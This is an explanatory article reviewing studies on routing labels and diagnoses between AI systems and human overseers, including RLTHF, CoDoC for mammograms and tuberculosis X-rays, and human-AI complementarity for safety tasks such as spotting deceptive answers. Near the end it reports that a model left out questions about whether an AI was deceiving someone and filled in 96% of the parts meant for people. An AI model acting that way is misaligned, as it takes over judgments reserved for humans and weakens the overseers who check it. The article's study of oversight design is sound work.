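### Sending people the labels a model probably got wrong

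Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried this on the comparisons that developers use for RLHF. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback". The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every comparison.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those choices.
3. For each comparison, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. A large positive difference means that the choice fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other choices. A small or negative one means that it doesn't.
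4. Software reverses the choices with the most negative differences, and people relabel the next most doubtful ones.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels they trust most, then repeat the process.

They ran these rounds on a random quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label all the data. People labelled about 9,700 (6%) of the 161,000 comparisons in a dataset of chatbot answers, and about 6,500 (7%) of the 93,000 comparisons in a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers then trained a small language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before this training.

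| Labels used for training | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A small share of the human labels matched full annotation on both tasks, but these labels came from existing datasets, not new annotation, and the researchers knew that many were wrong. They therefore trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, which was 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. The gold labels were then, in effect, that model's predictions. Such labels are probably more consistent than real raters' choices and easier for another reward model to learn, so a company that hired people to label 6% of its data might gain less.

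In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, besides finding the doubtful comparisons, the researchers counted each human label four times and left out many doubtful AI labels. Five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on chatbot answers from 75.0%, with no human labels, to 87.7%. Without the extra weighting and the omissions, the same amount of human labelling raised accuracy only to 75.8%.

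RLTHF looks for choices that don't fit the general pattern, so it can miss mistakes that are part of the pattern. If GPT-4o consistently chose longer answers, the reward model would learn to score those choices highly, and people would see them only in the sample of high-scoring choices that Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have them check. That sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 of the chatbot comparisons, which is enough to notice a widespread problem but probably not one limited to cardiology.

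### Sending people the facts an AI is unsure about

The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment used a simpler signal. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and measured its confidence by the share of remaining runs that agreed. If confidence was 62% or less, they used the majority vote of online raters. Otherwise, they used the AI's verdict.

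This sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. The AI was right about 60.5% of those, and unaided people were right about 71.3%.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The last arrangement produced about 69 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. Rating each of the 280 sentences five or six times would take about 100 hours at the pace of the raters who saw evidence, or roughly an hour and a half per extra correct verdict. That much time could be worthwhile for checking medical advice but not film trivia.

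Some of the gain may not carry over to new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing the results on these. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain. Some of the raters who saw evidence had also practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so practice may account for part of the difference between the last two rows.

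The comparison described earlier, in which different raters saw different parts of the AI's output, is a fairer test of evidence versus verdicts. The figures below cover the same 280 sentences but count individual ratings instead of majority votes.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
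| Those plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other published figures. Offering a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy didn't stop raters from relying too much on wrong verdicts.

The gold labels came from three raters per sentence who were trained in fact-checking, which made them better qualified than the online raters but not necessarily specialists in the subject. A lack of specialist knowledge matters little for a sentence such as "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which most people could check with a search engine, but it would matter more for a claim about whether two drugs are safe for a patient with weak kidneys.

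### Dividing scans between AI and radiologists

Cancer screening allows a stricter test because the overseers are real experts and a biopsy can later show who was right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use an AI's reading of a scan or send the scan to radiologists.

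CoDoC learns from past scans for which it has the AI's score for how likely disease is, the radiologists' decision and the medical outcome. It estimates whether the AI or the radiologists were more accurate at each score, and sends new scans to radiologists when the score is in the range where they did better. For example, the AI may be more reliable when its score is very low, and radiologists when the score is middling. A hospital can choose how much weight to give missed cancers relative to false alarms. CoDoC doesn't need access to the AI's inner workings, so it can work with commercial products.

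The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the usual procedure, two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Human readings per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, sending doubtful scans through the usual procedure | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
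| CoDoC, sending doubtful scans to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The third row shows the best result. CoDoC found about as many cancers as the usual procedure with a third of the readings, and the number of women called back for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the one-reader version as more accurate than the usual procedure. This is questionable because, although that version raised fewer false alarms, the share of cancers it found was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 13 fewer women's cancers in this group.

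The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, while reading every scan. If they saw only the scans CoDoC sent them, they would know the AI was unsure, and might become more suspicious or more tired. Google DeepMind (2023) itself called these "hypothetical medical settings" when it announced the results.

Hospitals have also used AI on live cases. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people still read every mammogram. If they decided not to call a woman back but the AI had flagged her scan, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas marked. This can catch cancers that the first readers missed, but it adds work. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* covers studies in which AI cleared the lowest-risk scans without a human reading them. The share it cleared ranged from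 20% to 70%.

CoDoC was also useful in a population new to the diagnostic AI. When Dvijotham and colleagues used the AI from the English test on women at an American screening centre, its accuracy fell. After they adjusted CoDoC using 8,783 local cases, it found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the centre's usual single reader, with 55% fewer readings. But the centre's radiologists were used to these patients, so the scans were unfamiliar only to the AI. CoDoC also needs some local cases with known outcomes, though perhaps not many, since the researchers report an improvement even with only 40.

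### When the AI is better than the people

CoDoC's tuberculosis results come from Bangladesh, where radiologists and five commercial AI programs read chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test, which provided the gold labels. All five programs were more accurate than the radiologists, but CoDoC still improved three of them. It cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis and required a human reading for one in every three or four X-rays.

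The router didn't improve the two strongest programs. To find out whether a better one could have, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a router on the answers to the test cases and let it choose up to ten separate score ranges whose cases would go to radiologists. Even with these advantages, it barely beat the programs alone, so these programs' confidence scores were almost useless for finding mistakes that the radiologists could correct.

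Lay overseers face the same difficulty on specialist questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routers on question sets that included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of online participants. The best router reached 69.3%, only about four more correct answers than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The researchers note that specialists might have helped much more, particularly on the two expert-level sets.

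Several of the same researchers then chose tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected at least three ratings for each of 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers, judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe and answering questions about different cultures. A vote among the raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time.

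| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either the human or the AI had it, and would score 78.0%. The real routers scored far lower. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, routing scored on average 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources for every item.

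The table helps explain why. When exactly one side is right, the people are right only 45% of the time (12.7 ÷ 28.2), so sending them a random selection of these cases would lower accuracy. A router needs a signal that separates the 12.7% from the 15.5%, and Sonnet's confidence is only a moderately good signal. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time. Some of the 12.7% may also be errors in the gold labels, which the researchers required to be only 90% accurate.

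People were less useful as a check on the model when they had AI assistance. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice that its overseers were correcting far fewer of the model's mistakes. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the researchers caution that they can't be sure the assistance caused the change.

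Replacing people with a second model has a similar drawback, because the two models' mistakes overlap more. Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's and models' mistakes. A perfect router choosing between the two models would have scored 74.9%, while one choosing between people and either model would have scored 78–79%. People can therefore be worth consulting even when they are less accurate than the second model, but only if the router can select their judgments when they are more likely to be right.

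### Choosing among people who know different things

These routers choose between an AI and a group of people without considering what each person knows. Researchers have tested routing by expertise mostly on artificial experts. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) simulated experts who recognise their own two kinds of animal 94% of the time and other animals 75% of the time, and guess at everything else. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used real people's labels for pictures of everyday objects and animals, but added mistakes outside each group's assigned categories. Its router learned to send pictures to the more suitable groups.

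Software can learn who knows what if the differences are clear and it has enough examples, but real organisations may not have enough. Suppose a company has 50 reviewers and 20 subjects, and wants 30 decisions with gold labels for each reviewer in each subject. It would need to check 30,000 decisions, and would still know each person's accuracy only roughly. Asking reviewers which languages and subjects they know takes much less work, and the company could keep its checks for the subjects where mistakes do the most harm.

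People's accuracy also changes from hour to hour. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most routers ignore fatigue and other changes, and propose one that uses each expert's recent results. This could work where the right answers are known soon, as when a company mixes questions with known answers into a rater's tasks. It would be much harder in cancer screening, where the English data included 39 months of follow-up.

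Changing the model can also make a router outdated. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online-shop data that gives each case a quick AI answer or a slower one with reasoning, or sends it to a person. Its developers recommend recalibrating or retraining the router for every new pair of models.

Experts can have more influence if they improve the instructions instead of judging cases one at a time. The system in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreements between models to choose which cases experts see. The models then use the experts' input to revise the codebook, the written rules for labelling. The revised codebook worked better than one that experts wrote by hand, and a single clarification could improve thousands of later labels. But experts won't see a case if all the models make the same mistake, and the overlap between Sonnet's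 and Gemini's errors suggests this could happen often.

Human judgments can also serve as examples for a model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared methods of labelling pairs of answers by how often each method's labels matched the project's own human-verified labels.

| Who labelled | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
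| Models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with relevant examples retrieved for each case | 93% | 84% |

Human guidance helped the models on both kinds of question. But the gold labels came from the same project, so the scores may partly reflect how closely each method resembled the project's way of checking.

Another approach divides a single case among several annotators. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) proposes splitting a labelling task into parts and assigning them to different kinds of annotators within a budget. For the heart-drug question, an AI could find the relevant passages, a layperson could check that the quotations are accurate, and a pharmacist could spend time only on the part that requires their expertise, deciding whether the passages apply to the patient.

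Dividing a judgment fails if the split leaves out the question that matters. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide up conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. It produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy on the deception tasks didn't improve. Shi and colleagues found a different problem in an experiment on questions about culture. The model was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so most raters only reviewed its answers.
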